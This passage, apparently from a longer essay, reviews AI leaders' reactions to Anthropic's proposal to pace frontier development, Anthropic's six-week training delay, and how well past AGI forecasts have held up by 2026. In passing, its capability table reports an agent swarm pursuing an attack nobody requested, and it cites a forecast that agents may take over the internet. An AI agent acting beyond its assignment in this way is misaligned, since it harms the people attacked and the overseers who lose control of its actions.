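Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy. Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That fits what he told the Asilomar panel about developers agreeing to stop and check their systems. He is warier of laws, and told the Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

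The governments the plan depends on were less receptive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

#### A six-week delay

In November Anthropic slowed down on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from work on AI's abilities to safety and alignment. The company also barred each new model from research on the next one's abilities for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

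The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so ten redesigns take about two years.

| Wait between one redesign and the next | Time for ten redesigns |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years |
| 14 days | 2.3 years |
| 60 days | 3.5 years |
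| 90 days | 4.2 years |

A 90-day wait limits developers to about four rounds a year, however clever the systems become. Anthropic's own rule, a 14-day wait, still allows 26, so it would do little against a true intelligence explosion.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. At Asilomar, Nick Bostrom had hoped that the leading developer would be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the critical time. In 2026 no American company seems able to do that unless its domestic rivals slow down as well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

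Critics objected to the plan for opposing reasons. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also said strict rules would protect the large companies from competition. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thought Anthropic's standards were far too low. In his view, a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example also makes its rivals race harder.

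Amodei, Altman and Hassabis see unpublished results, which is a reason to give their forecasts more weight. But investors pay more for a company that seems close to human-level AI, so company heads have a financial reason to say it is near. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share offering before the September essay. A call to slow down is somewhat more credible because it can cost the company money, though it also advertises how powerful the product is.

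### The abilities that speakers called missing

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio named abilities that machines lacked instead of predicting years, so the fairest way to test their talks is against what machines can do now. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The best recent list of remaining gaps comes from Hassabis, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. In an April 2026 interview that Tom's Guide summarised, he named continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning.

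| Ability | Who called it missing | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without labels | LeCun, Bengio | Developers train leading models first on unlabelled text |
| Understanding language | George, Mitchell, Bengio | Models write most code at major AI companies and summarise meetings, but can lose track of details in long conversations |
| Planning and goals | Sutton, George, Mitchell | Agents complete tasks of many steps, and a swarm pursued an attack that nobody had requested |
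| Learning from continuing experience | Sutton, Mitchell | Still missing, according to Hassabis |
| Connecting distant events | Bengio | Memory is still a weakness, according to Hassabis |
| Sound reasoning about unfamiliar situations | Bengio | Models solve hard mathematics but make basic logical mistakes |
| Awareness of one's own skill | Mitchell | Models still give wrong answers confidently |
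| Enough computing power | Bengio | Hassabis called computing the biggest bottleneck in April |

LeCun was largely right about learning without labels. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which fits his definition of common sense as filling in blanks. But he emphasised video more than text, and developers don't train today's language models with the adversarial networks he favoured. Sutton's view that general methods with enough computation outperform built-in human insight also looks strong, since one kind of training has produced models that can translate, program and do mathematics.

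Tom Mitchell's point about education has held up equally well. Unlike a person who learns something at work, a model does not automatically update its underlying knowledge after a conversation, so a user may have to supply the same information again. Mitchell and Sutton wanted machines to overcome a similar limitation by learning from years of experience. Mitchell's demand for a body matters less for the forecasts, because Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive abilities.

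Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, but this is Anthropic's own figure and measures only the volume of code. If writing code takes up a third of an engineer's work, a model that writes 80% of the code does about 27% of the job. The rest includes choosing what to build and noticing when something has gone wrong. Amodei wrote in November that no AI could yet build its successor without people, though one might be able to "in the near future".

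If, as in the earlier example about unsolved problems, each of Hassabis's three missing abilities has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and researchers work on all three at once, the chance of having them all reaches 50% in about 2049. For it to reach 50% by spring 2029, each ability would need a 50% chance of arriving within about thirteen months. Hassabis must therefore expect either much faster progress on each ability or a single advance that provides several of them. Agents that help with the research could speed up progress, and Sutton's history of AI is a reason to expect the single advance.

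### Expired and open forecasts

| Forecast | When it runs out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| George, 2015: "no way" that researchers solve the fundamental problems within 5 years | January 2020 | Expired, correct |
| George, 2015: a "small possibility" within 10 years | January 2025 | Expired, consistent with events |
| Etzioni, 2015: no responsible person would expect superintelligence within 5 to 10 years | 2025 | Expired; none had arrived |
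| Amodei, September 2026: agents may be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open |
| Suleyman, 2026: AI automates all white-collar work | About mid-2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025: better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026: AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
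| Sutton, 2015: 25% chance of human-level AI | 2030 | Open |
| George, 2015: over 50% chance that the problems are solved | January 2035 | Open |
| Sutton, 2015: 50% chance of human-level AI | 2040 | Open |

Sceptics did well among the forecasts whose dates have passed, partly because forecasts that something will not happen soon are the first to expire. Sutton's projected date for Go has also passed, and it was far too late. Oren Etzioni was right about superintelligence itself, but less so about what responsible people would expect. Before Etzioni's ten years were up, Amodei was projecting that machines would be better than almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years.

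Several of the open forecasts may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. A forecast worded as "may be able to" can be true even if no attack happens. Musk's remark that AI could surpass all of humanity within days depends on first building a machine as inventive as the most inventive person, which nobody has done. Kurzweil expected people to argue for years about whether human-level AI had arrived, and that argument has already begun. More than a fifth of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought that AGI, defined fairly loosely, already existed.

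### Why the medians cannot be scored yet

The published medians did not rule out an early arrival of human-level AI. For each median, the table shows the probability a researcher should have given to an early arrival if they thought human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year.

| Poll and median | Chance of arrival by January 2027 | Chance of arrival by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| San Juan, 2045 | 24% | 29% |
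| San Juan, 2055 | 19% | 23% |
| Asilomar, 2047 | 21% | 26% |

If human-level AI had not arrived by January 2027, that would match what each of these researchers expected with 76% to 81% confidence. If it arrived in 2029, each would have given its arrival by then about a one-in-four chance. That outcome would favor Kurzweil's forecast over theirs, but it would hardly show that theirs were unreasonable. Real researchers may have put less probability on the early years, which would make a 2029 arrival a worse miss.

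Waiting until 2045 would not settle the matter either. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this method can't distinguish a good 50% year from a bad one on a single event. Sutton's 25% chance by 2030 is more useful because it will score 0.06 if human-level AI has not arrived by then and 0.56 if it has. A 10% year from each attendee would have been easier to judge for the same reason.

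A researcher can also learn from the years that pass without human-level AI. If someone gives it the same chance of arriving every year and hears no other news, each year without it moves the date by which they consider it 50% likely one year later. The Asilomar attendee who said 2047 would say 2057 by January 2027. That person would need to have seen encouraging progress to keep saying 2047, and a great deal of it to move to 2029, as Hassabis evidently thinks he has.

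### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the median forecasts now look too late. Machines have gained several abilities that LeCun, Bengio and Dileep George thought would need new methods, and Kurzweil's date, an outlier in 2017, is now the late end of Hassabis's range. Published AI researchers, most of whom don't run companies, have also moved their forecast earlier, from 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey to 2042 in its latest. On this reading, attendees underestimated how much a general method could achieve once companies paid for enough computing.

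On another reading, the medians are still reasonable. Human-level AI has not arrived by a demanding definition, and Mitchell and Bengio would recognise the abilities that Hassabis says current systems lack. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. Most of the earliest dates also come from people who are selling the technology or trying to make governments act.

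Progress since 2017 supports the first reading more strongly than the remaining gaps support the second, because someone who expected human-level AI in 2047 could easily have expected more gaps to remain in 2026. But that is a judgement about speed so far, and the forecasts differ mainly over continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning. A date around 2029 is plausible if AI agents can soon do most of the research on those three problems, but the Asilomar median could still be about right if the problems need ideas that each take people a decade to find.
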